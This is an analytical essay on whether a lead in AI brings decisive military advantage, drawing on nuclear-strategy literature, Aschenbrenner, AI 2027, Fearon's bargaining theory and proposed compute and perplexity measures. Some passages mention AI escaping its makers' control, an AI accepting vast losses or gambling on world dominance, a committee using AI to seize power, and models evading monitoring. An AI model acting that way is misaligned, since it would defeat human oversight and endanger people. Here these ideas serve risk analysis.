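Lieber and Press see competition as a reasonable response to changing technology. A force that can survive an attack today may not survive one in 20 years, so a state has reason to protect its own weapons and look for ways to strike the other side's. They do not claim that either superpower could have won a nuclear war in the later Cold War. In an earlier article, Lieber and Press (2016) wrote that a disarming strike by either side had become impossible by the mid-1960s.

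Green examined American decisions between 1969 and 1979, drawing on about 20,000 pages of documents. He found that civilian leaders under Nixon, Ford and Carter repeatedly chose to compete, which counts against the older explanation that the armed forces and their suppliers drove the arms race. Because the United States was better at developing advanced technology and the Soviet Union was better at building in quantity, American officials used arms control to cap numbers while they improved accuracy and other qualities. On this reading, the SALT talks were one way the United States competed. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made an agreement harder to verify.

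The Soviet deterrent was also less secure than outsiders knew. A former senior American intelligence official told Green and a colleague that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea "on a signal". Green still concludes that the Soviet Union kept its ability to retaliate throughout the Cold War, because its land-based missiles were hard to destroy when its submarines were most exposed.

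Green's account of the benefits differs from Kroenig's. Green argues that a state can gain in peacetime by making its rival unsure about the future of the rival's own deterrent, even if this never helps the state win a crisis. The rival may spend more on protecting its missiles and less on other forces, or may avoid confrontations altogether, and allies may trust the stronger state's promises more. Although Henry Kissinger asked in 1974 what anyone could do with strategic superiority, he believed while in office that counterforce weapons would help hold NATO together and divert Soviet defence spending.

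Glaser also reviewed this book in Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues' *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021). He accepted that he would have to revise his own theory somewhat to account for the evidence on Soviet submarines. But he noticed that the officials in Green's documents seldom estimated how many Soviet weapons would survive an American attack. They mostly said that the United States had a technical lead or could hit more targets. A 1972 study for the National Security Council is a partial exception. It found that improved American missiles might leave only 35 Soviet intercontinental missiles intact. If leaders had believed that superiority worked by reducing damage at home, as Kroenig's theory requires, such estimates should have been central to their discussions.

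In *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, George Perkovich (2021) objects that Green argues against a straw-man version of the theory. Glaser makes the related point that the theory always allowed for a state spending what it needed to keep its retaliatory forces safe. Such spending accounts for new submarines and mobile missiles, but not for decades of work on weapons for destroying the other side's silos.

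The record is good evidence that American leaders thought an advantage was worth paying for, but much weaker evidence that they were right or that leaders elsewhere agreed. China was content with a small arsenal for most of the Cold War, and Green admits that his theory cannot explain this. American interest in superiority has lasted. Preble and Ruiz note that in 2023 a bipartisan commission of 12 experts, including Kroenig, called for a nuclear force that is larger, different in composition, or both.

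Even a mistaken belief that superiority helps could affect a crisis. If both governments think the better-armed side will hold out longer, the weaker side may give way early, and the outcome will appear to confirm the belief. A government that does not share the belief would not give way for that reason, so the same margin of superiority could help a state a great deal against one rival and not at all against another.

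### AI in a conventional confrontation

A gradual advantage can matter more in conventional forces than in nuclear ones. Avey describes the stability-instability paradox, which he traces to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. If neither side can disarm the other and both know it, each may feel safer starting a conventional war because it expects the other to avoid nuclear escalation. Glaser argues that a modest ability to limit nuclear damage would matter much less for deterrence than the balance of resolve and the quality of American conventional forces. AI that improves conventional forces could therefore be useful even if neither side can disarm the other.

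Suppose mobile missile launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. If an armed force takes 60 minutes to find a launcher, decide to attack it and hit it, 14 per cent of launchers will still be there. If better AI cuts the time to 30 minutes, the figure rises to 37 per cent. It reaches 61 per cent at 15 minutes and 78 per cent at seven and a half, but the next halving adds only ten points. Superiority in speed is useful throughout this range, but further increases add less once most launchers no longer have time to escape.

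Partial success is worth having in a conventional fight. Destroying 61 of an enemy's 100 launchers greatly weakens it if they are conventional, but if they are nuclear, the remaining 39 could still destroy the attacker's cities. Faster planning and better intelligence could also bring gradual gains, such as moving supplies sooner or noticing an enemy build-up a day earlier. The risk calculation supports the same conclusion. If winning is worth 1 to each side, and a failed conventional clash means a loss of 1 for one side and 2 for the other, the first can accept a risk of failure of up to 50 per cent and the second up to 33 per cent, a difference that leaders could act on.

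*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), supports the premise. It argues that the more information a state can process with algorithms, the more likely it is to spot opportunities and dangers and gain a relative advantage. It does not estimate how much advantage a given lead in AI would bring.

The study also reports an experiment that might seem to count against a gradual advantage. In early 2023, CSIS ran two crisis games with 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that the intelligence estimate told only one group how capable Purple's AI was. Each player then chose three responses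 from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.

The first-round choices of the two groups did not differ significantly, and more than 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of response. CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capabilities had not changed how players managed the crisis. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because it varied whether players knew Purple's level of AI, not the size of the gap. It also had so few players that it could have missed any effect that was not large. It does not show whether a state with a twofold lead in military AI would press harder than one with a small lead, or whether its rival would give way sooner.

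A conventional advantage also changes the nuclear risks. CSIS warns that a state attacking its rival's sensors and algorithms could blind the rival and set off an automated nuclear response. Even without such a system, a government that is losing a conventional war may come to believe its survival is at stake. Its V then rises, and if it rises fourfold, as in the last row of the table, the government can accept more nuclear risk than an opponent that would suffer half as much damage. A state that used its AI lead to win too much on the battlefield could therefore lose the advantage in resolve that the lead was supposed to give it.

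## The view that an AI lead becomes decisive past a threshold

Both views so far depend on the weaker side still being able to hurt the stronger one. Some writers on AI expect a large enough lead to remove that ability. The leader could then disarm its rivals while suffering little damage, so how much damage it would tolerate would no longer matter.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this position its usual name, a decisive strategic advantage, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition, which is enough of an advantage, in technology and other things, for "complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (Mateusz) describes large gains in power that fall short of this because they would not let a state dictate to everyone. For example, the United States might become strong enough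 to win a war against all the BRICS countries, a group that includes China and Russia, but only with sizeable losses. Or it might gain a much better bargaining position and still have to compromise.

### How a small lead could grow

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief that an AI lead can become decisive the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI can do most of the work of AI research, human experts no longer limit the pace of progress, and each generation of models builds the next one sooner. The first project to reach this point could turn even a small lead into one that nobody can close.

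The ratio between two projects' capabilities widens only if the growth rate rises with capability. If both projects grow by 10 per cent a month, a leader that starts 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead. In the invented example below, a project with twice the capability grows at twice the percentage rate, so capability I increases by 0.1 × I² a month instead of 0.1 × I.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio, rising growth rate | Ratio, steady growth rate |
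|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

The follower is about four weeks behind throughout, but capability grows far more in four weeks at the end than at the start. Shortly after month 9 the leader's capability becomes infinite, which is impossible, so a shortage of chips or electricity, or the time that experiments take, would have to slow its growth first. The lead matters little if that happens at month 5, but by month 9 the leader is 11 times as capable as its rival.

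Even then, the follower would reach 110 four weeks later unless something stopped it. To make its advantage last, the leader would have to halt the follower's project or do something else that the follower could not undo by catching up.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted the core of the argument in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed that very fast changes could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the rest of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change. He also pointed out that a team with a $1 billion budget would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output after a 10,000-fold rise in productivity.

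This objection is much weaker when the leader is a large state. A country that starts with a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share, only needs to triple its output to match everyone else combined, though that would still leave it far from dominating them.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that an AI lead could become decisive without a sudden jump. By a soft takeoff he meant roughly a second Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, so a one-year lead would be worth 10 to 100 years of industrial-era progress. He supported the claim with historical analogies. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he conceded that one of the key arguments was "importantly flawed" and offered a revised version.

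### Aschenbrenner's claim about years and months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, brought the idea to a much wider audience in June 2024. His argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, has four steps. First, AI automates AI research and produces superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts. A *Summary of Situational Awareness* places superintelligence about a year after AGI. Second, billions of automated scientists and engineers work on military technology and make a century of progress in less than a decade. Third, robots take over physical labour and build more and more factories. Finally, the leading state uses these gains to field billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors, and to cripple a rival's forces by hacking.

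Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead in military technology over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

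Aschenbrenner's numbers are roughly consistent, since a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30 years at the old pace if military technology advances ten times as fast as before. But he also says that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improves very rapidly. At ten times the old pace, three months are worth only two and a half years, far less than the coalition's advantage over Iraq. They would be worth 20 to 30 years only if technology advanced about 80 to 120 times as fast as before. Otherwise the leading state would need something it could use at once. He suggests superhuman hacking, swarms of small drones aimed at leaders, and new biological weapons.

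The Gulf War is also an imperfect guide. The coalition used equipment its forces had already bought and trained with, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrents too, but that claim needs its own evidence. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow things down. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, which gave him a financial interest in it.

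### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes the first of these steps almost month by month. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI has sped up progress in algorithms by 50 per cent. In mid-2026, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and its best company is about six months behind. By mid-2027, according to a summary of *AI 2027*, AI has multiplied the pace of research by ten, and a superhuman AI researcher follows.

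On these figures, a lead could become more valuable without getting longer. Six months of research at 1.5 times the normal speed produces as much progress as nine months at normal speed. At ten times the normal speed, it produces as much as five years. The follower's research would speed up too, but only when its own AI reached the same level.

The writers call much of the scenario guesswork. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the writers, said they made it detailed even though a specific story is less likely to come true than a vague one. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2027, and neither forecast has reached its date yet. Outside evaluators have begun to measure the first step, how much AI speeds up AI research, but the later steps could be wrong even if that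 one is right.

### Where the chain could slow down

The second step, from AI research to military research, is most plausible for problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written for Los Alamos National Laboratory by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), gives an example from code-breaking. Half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps $1 million. AI agents could generate and test 1,000 new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, an idea from an AI agent could be a million times less likely to work and still be better value. The paper puts the design of explosive charges and the detection of undersea vehicles in the same class. Generous, Cook and Pruet think a gap of several months could give a state a massive strategic advantage, but they give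 no calculation to support this.

Many weapons are expensive to test, and AI cannot shorten a flight or sea trial as easily as a calculation. Experts also disagree about how much AI will help science in general. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning that AI could slow science by making flawed theories predict well enough that scientists keep using them.

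Production is probably slower still. Aschenbrenner expects growth in the tens of per cent a year once robots can build robots. If the leader's economy grows by 30 per cent a year and its rival's by 3 per cent, the ratio of the leader's economy to its rival's rises by 26 per cent in the first year and about tenfold in ten years. An advantage in factories therefore needs a lead of several years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, and that on one view military strength depends mainly on the number of important weapons, such as drones, that a state has.

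A state with a lead of months would thus have to rely mostly on software, such as a cyber attack that disables a rival's forces before the rival catches up. With a lead of several years, it could also use new weapons and mass production. The claim that a lead of years would be decisive is more plausible, but it requires the state to stay ahead for much longer.

### Gradual, abrupt and narrow gains

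Pruet, Makanju and colleagues wrote their paper for OpenAI after interviewing senior national security officials and experts. They ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing capacity could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. The answer depends on how capability responds to resources, and they describe three possibilities.

- Capability improves gently as resources grow. A larger lead brings more benefit, with no point at which it suddenly becomes decisive.
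- Capability jumps. A state just past the jump can do things that a state just short of it cannot, so a small lead may be worth a great deal.
- AI becomes extraordinary in a few narrow fields, such as cyber security, and remains unremarkable in others. The authors call this "spiky AI".

The value of a narrow lead depends on the field. Superhuman skill at breaking into networks could be decisive against an enemy that depends on them to run its forces, but much less useful against one that can fight without them. However, frontier models have so far tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks together. If that continues, the first country past one threshold will probably be the first past many.

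The paper does not say which case is right. The difference matters even before any state has a decisive advantage, because the trailing side has a stronger motive to attack the leader's AI programme if it expects a jump.

### The planning-depth argument

Pruet and colleagues show how a jump could happen by considering how far ahead a planner can see. A planner's horizon is the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably judge the consequences, given limited time, computing power and information. Some military situations contain traps, which are moves that look good at first but turn out badly several moves later. For example, an army might accept an easier supply route and discover several moves later that it can no longer defend the route.

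A trap that becomes visible only after n moves catches any planner that looks fewer than n moves ahead. The other side can set it deliberately only if it can look at least n moves ahead. In a made-up campaign with three possible traps, which become visible after 4, 6 and 10 moves, the leader's options are as follows.

| Leader's horizon | Rival's horizon | Difference | Traps the leader can use |
|---|---|---|---|
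| 5 | 4 | 1 | None |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | One |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | None |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | One |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | Three |

A state that can plan one move further ahead than its rival can gain more from that lead than it would from a lead of three moves. Suppose the outcome of a campaign depends on a trap that takes ten moves of planning. Being able to plan ten moves ahead against a rival's nine would then decide the campaign, while planning nine ahead against a rival's six would make no difference, because neither state could plan far enough for the trap.

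The argument also suggests that a planner with ten times its rival's computing capacity might see only one move further ahead. This would be so if every decision had ten options and the planner examined them all, because each further move would then take ten times as much computing. The extra move may or may not reveal a trap. Better software can discard bad options early and look further with the same computing, so a lead in computing need not produce an equal lead in planning.

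Real wars are less predictable than this. A planner that predicts each move correctly 90 per cent of the time has only a 35 per cent chance of predicting ten in a row. A ten-move trap will often fail for reasons that nobody foresaw, which makes the jump in value less sharp. The weaker planner can also keep reserves or refuse an offer that looks too good. And a trap usually wins a battle or a campaign, so the argument gives more support to the claim that a small lead can have a sudden effect than to the claim that it can produce world domination.

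### Whether the level or the gap matters

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single level of AI is decisive. They picture progress as a series of capability levels. Supporters of a race seem to assume that some level N gives a state a decisive advantage over every rival below it, even one at level N − 1. But progress may be more continuous. Very advanced AI might let a state dominate a rival that has today's AI, but not one whose AI is only slightly worse. A state might need to be at level 30, for example, to dominate a rival at level 15.

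If AI becomes decisive at a fixed level, say level 30, a state that reaches it dominates a rival at level 29, and a race to be first makes sense. If the gap between the two states matters instead, a one-level lead gains almost nothing. The leader needs a wide margin, and the follower can stay safe at any level by keeping close, which is easier than pulling far ahead.

The length of the lead in months depends on the pace of AI research. If each level takes two months, a gap of 15 levels is a lead of two and a half years. If research speeds up until each level takes a week, the same gap is a lead of less than four months. Aschenbrenner's claim about months can therefore still hold despite the objection, but only if progress is extremely fast.

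The level of a state's AI probably matters for some tasks, and the gap between it and its rival's AI for others. When the target cannot change quickly, such as a cipher already in use or a submarine already built, an attacker good enough to defeat it succeeds however good the rival's newest AI is. The gap matters more when the rival can use its own AI to respond, as in a contest between hackers and defenders. A state one level behind may therefore be exposed until it has replaced its old systems, and safe after that.

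A wide gap is also hard to open. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival might steal the leader's model or train its own model on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could match them by stealing what it needed.

### How much of a lead each holder needs

Mateusz gives a more extreme example than Vietnam or the Taliban of a state failing to impose its will despite a huge technical advantage. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have only Stone Age technology, but they have driven off many of the outsiders who tried to make contact. The example shows more about what outsiders are willing to do than about technology. An industrialised state could take the island by force in a day, but outsiders hold back because they have little to gain and would not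 accept killing the islanders.

How much loss the leading side will accept matters just as much when the rival is strong. In a discussion prompted by *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, its author said that the size of a decisive advantage varies. A state that cares about its civilians needs a lead large enough to win with almost no losses. A government or an AI system that tolerates risk, cares mainly about the distant future or could rebuild easily can act on a much smaller lead. One commenter imagined an AI that would accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side because the surviving 1 per cent could restore the rest from copies.

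Under the earlier formula for acceptable risk, an attack is worth making only if its chance of success exceeds C/(V + C), where V is the value of success and C is the loss from failure. The last column applies this to the earlier example of 200 separate nuclear sites, in which the attack fails if even one site survives.

| Cost of failure relative to value of success | Chance of success needed | Highest failure rate per site |
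|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as large | 99.9% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Equal | 50% | 1 in 290 |

The most risk-tolerant attacker in the table can accept a failure rate almost 700 times as high as the most cautious one can. A commenter in KatjaGrace's reading group similarly argued that if the United States had faced even odds of world dominance and destruction just after 1945, it would probably have refused the gamble, while an AI system indifferent to risk might have taken it.

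No single margin is therefore decisive for every state. A lead that is harmless under a cautious government could become dangerous after a change of leader, even if the technology stays the same. The essay predicts that authoritarian states will have fewer qualms about sacrifice than democracies. That is plausible, but an autocrat may also refuse risks for fear of losing power. The essay adds that a government whose factories no longer need workers has less practical reason to protect its people, so automation could lower the margin a state requires.

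### Keeping control of the lead

To gain a decisive advantage, a state must also be able to control its AI, since a system that escapes control gives no state an advantage over its rivals. Amadori and colleagues identify a central assumption of the dominance doctrine, that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to keep it under control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the very fast progress that produces a large lead makes control less likely, because it leaves less time to find faults in each generation of models before the next one arrives.

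Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a long enough lead to slow down when safety requires it, perhaps by six months at a critical point. A state that is two years ahead could wait six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a state that is two months ahead would end up four months behind. He concludes that a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety. If he is also right that a lead of months could be decisive, states in a close race have the most reason to hurry, even though they are the least able to do so safely.

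In the scenario AI 2027, China is only a few months behind as superintelligence approaches, and the United States presses on despite signs that its AI may not share its makers' goals. The United States could also lose its advantage to the small committee that controls its AI project, which could try to use the AI to seize power.

Racing faster can therefore make a state's lead more likely to be decisive and still leave that state worse off. In an invented example, a careful project has a 40 per cent chance of gaining a decisive lead and a 95 per cent chance of controlling what it builds, and so a 38 per cent chance of both. If racing raises the first figure to 80 per cent but cuts the second to 40 per cent, the chance of both falls to 32 per cent, and the chance of losing control of a very powerful system rises from 5 per cent to 60 per cent.

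## The view that rivals cannot know the margin

Some writers doubt that either government will know the size of a lead in AI, although calculations about a decisive lead assume that both do. If these writers are right, each state will act on its own estimate of the gap, and the two estimates may differ. The true margin would still affect who wins a war, but whether the two sides fight at all could depend more on their mistakes about it.

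Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher hold a version of this view. In his essay on their book, Gardels writes that the superpowers avoided nuclear war because they reached "a secure degree of certitude" about each other's forces and intentions, through constant contact between leaders and through arms control. He sees no such certainty between the United States and China. He adds that historians blame similar uncertainty, combined with a bloc mentality, for the First World War.

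### Counting warheads and observing AI

The superpowers did not have this certainty at first. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, while the United States was already committed to building hundreds. Later treaties let inspectors visit bases and check the numbers. Silos were easy to count because they take a long time to build and cannot move.

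A photograph of a data centre is less informative. An analyst can estimate how much electricity the building uses and perhaps how many chips it holds, but not how good the models are or what they are used for. Pruet and colleagues warn that a state could make an important discovery in a small data centre and that a rival might find this essentially impossible to detect from outside. Major scientific advances used to need many people and a lot of money, which gave other countries some idea of what was going on.

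In an essay on superintelligence and deterrence, the Modern War Institute at West Point calls this a problem of "threshold observability", meaning whether a state can tell that its rival has crossed a critical line. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on special paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that their monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. According to the essay, nothing like those filters is likely to exist for detecting the first superintelligence. States may also recognize it only in stages, because a very capable system might not resemble human intelligence. Even the state that built it might be unsure for a while about what it had.

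The contrast with nuclear weapons has limits. The 1949 test showed that the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but not how many it had or whether it could deliver them. Companies also sell access to many of their best AI models, so foreign governments can test them. Unreleased models and military uses of AI are harder to observe.

### Private information as a cause of war

The political scientist James Fearon explained how hidden strength can lead to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War harms both sides, so there should be a peaceful division of whatever they are disputing that leaves both better off than fighting would. Fearon argued that one reason states sometimes fail to find it is that each has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. A weak state would claim to be strong just as a strong state would, so neither side has much reason to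 believe the other.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, a war would cost each of them 5, and each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. A expects a war to be worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55, so it will not accept less than 55 in a settlement. B reasons the same way. They cannot divide 100 into two shares of 55, so no settlement satisfies both. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change the beliefs or the cost.

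| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Cost of war to each | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Room for a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 5 | 55 | 55 | None |
| 60% | 40% | 5 | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| 90% | 10% | 5 | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| 60% | 60% | 15 | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 5 | 35 | 35 | 30 |

When the two sides agree about the odds, there is as much room for a settlement at 90 to 10 as at 60 to 40. The larger margin gives A more of the territory but does not make war more likely. This is the best argument for the view that uncertainty matters more than the margin itself. The argument assumes that the sides can divide the territory and will keep to the deal. Fearon treated the fear of growing weaker later as a separate cause of war.

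A settlement is also easier to reach when war would do more damage. If war would do each side damage worth 15, both can think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning and still settle. A nuclear war would do so much more damage than most disputes are worth that disagreement about who would win could hardly rule out a settlement. Disagreement about how much damage each side would suffer is more dangerous. A state that secretly believes it can disarm its rival may be willing to fight over demands that the rival thinks are a bluff.

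### Concealing or revealing an advantage

A state that is stronger than its rival thinks may lose some of its advantage by proving it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by Brendan Green and Austin Long, examines this problem for secret military capabilities in peacetime. For example, a hidden ability to find missile launchers cannot deter a rival while it stays secret, but the rival can counter it once it is revealed. Green and Long argue that the choice depends on how well the rival could respond and on whether the state has other ways to do the same job. A state with several ways of tracking submarines risks less by revealing one of them.

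In the example of A and B, suppose the chances are even until A discovers a way to disable B's air defences, which raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent. B doesn't know this and still thinks it has a 50 per cent chance. With war costing each side 5, A now wants at least 75 and B wants at least 45, so they cannot settle. If A reveals its method and B repairs most of the fault, A's chance might fall to 55 per cent. They could then settle, but A could expect only about 5 more than before its discovery. A therefore has good reason to keep the method secret, which leaves the two states disagreeing about their chances and makes war possible.

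AI probably makes this dilemma worse, at least for software. A navy needs years to replace a noisy submarine, but it may be able to repair a flaw in a network within days of learning about it. States can show off drones and data centres without making them much less useful, while an attack on a network usually has to stay secret to work.

A state or company can show its general ability without revealing a particular method, for example by publishing test scores, but it may be reluctant to publish even those. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

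METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. In Fearon's account, by contrast, each state knows its own strength and hides it, so honest disclosure would help. If a developer with full access cannot be sure how fast it is moving, its rivals would remain unsure even if it were completely honest with them.

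### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI described an advantage that outsiders cannot see. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and that they had reported them to the US government and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

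A foreign government that reads the statement learns that the weaknesses exist, but not which of its own systems they affect or how much computing an attack would need. It also doesn't learn how long anyone in the United States has known about them, and so how long someone could have been exploiting them. Old messages may be at risk too, since an adversary can store encrypted data and decrypt it years later. Partial disclosure can also cause alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

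Pruet and colleagues recall that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography years before anyone described it openly. They call this a "technological secret" because a sufficiently clever person or AI could find it independently. Keeping a "social secret", such as what ministers said in a private meeting, mostly depends on good security and on how hard people are to predict. AI could make technological secrets harder to keep, because a rival can rediscover them without stealing anything, and harder to detect, because the rival can do this in private.

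The discoveries of 2026 may give little national advantage. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a laboratory in another country could do the same, and the companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. The weaknesses also expose everyone who relies on the affected cryptography, including Americans. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. On Green and Long's reasoning, a warning makes sense when rivals may soon find the same flaw and the state's own systems depend on the repair. The US government has called on everyone to switch faster, which gives up some of any intelligence value the flaws had.

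A state might keep a flaw secret if it existed only in its rival's systems, because the state would have less reason to disclose it than a flaw it also had to repair in its own. The public cases of AI finding weaknesses are probably a poor guide to the number that governments keep secret.

### Measuring national computing

If rivals could measure each other's AI, they might disagree less about the odds. Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of national resources. The first, National Inference Compute, is the rate at which a country can sustain output from its models at a given quality. Inference means running a finished model, and output is usually measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text.

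In a crisis, National Inference Compute would indicate how much AI work a country could do at once, such as how many intercepted messages it could translate or how many networks it could search for flaws. It would also give some idea of how difficult that work could be, because models can solve some problems only by using a great deal of computing. But it would not show whether a country's best model could do something that no rival's model could do with any amount of computing. It is also hard to check from outside, because a country can double it without adding chips by halving the computing it needs for each token.

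The second measure, Compute Mobilization Latency, is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and that capacity coming online. In an invented example, country X has 100 units of computing and needs 60 days to mobilise them, while country Y has 30 units and needs two days. In a two-week crisis, Y can use its 30 units for 12 days and X can use none of its 100. X does not catch up in total work done until about day 85.

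Kissinger and his co-authors asked about inferiority in a crisis, and latency is a closer measure of that than total computing. In a short crisis, a country with less than a third of its rival's computing may have more usable computing. However, computing that is online helps only if officers have the software and training to use it. A government would also need realistic exercises to learn its own latency, and an exercise held during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

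### What perplexity would reveal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed measuring the models themselves by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. He admits that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

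His aim is to pace AI development, not to compare armed forces. A shared measure would still help governments judge who is ahead, and perplexity remains useful after models have mastered the usual tests.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's figures in reply but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

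Models with roughly the same loss can differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had capability scores of 127 and 149. A government that judged models by perplexity could even rank them in the wrong order. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137.

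Perplexity can also miss years of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models had become far more capable in other ways. He adds that companies are difficult to compare because the scores depend on the data and on how each developer divides text into tokens. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rises about half as fast as the capability of the best models. An accurate figure for a rival's perplexity would therefore gradually become a worse guide to its abilities.

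Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could have infinite perplexity because it never produced the letter Z, yet still be extremely capable. They think that a third party could build a shared set of test data, but that auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks. Companies in one country might accept such audits, but rival governments would be much less likely to, since the auditors would also learn many of the methods that the state wants to hide.

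A state that wanted to hide its strength might try to make its perplexity look worse, and one that wanted to deter a rival might train on the test data to make it look better. Fearon's problem of misrepresentation therefore applies to perplexity as well as to leaders' speeches.

Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Overall ability is the most relevant of these to a crisis, but a score on fixed tests is a weak guide to performance against an enemy that adapts. The proposed measures could usefully correct a large error about which country has more computing power or better models. But none of them would reveal a particular secret, such as a way into a rival's command network, and uncertainty about such secrets is the most dangerous kind.

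### When uncertainty restrains

Uncertainty can also prevent an attack, because a state that does not know what its rival has hidden cannot trust its own estimate of success. The Modern War Institute expects persistent doubt about the nuclear balance to encourage arms races and more aggressive spying, but thinks it may also weaken the incentive to strike first.

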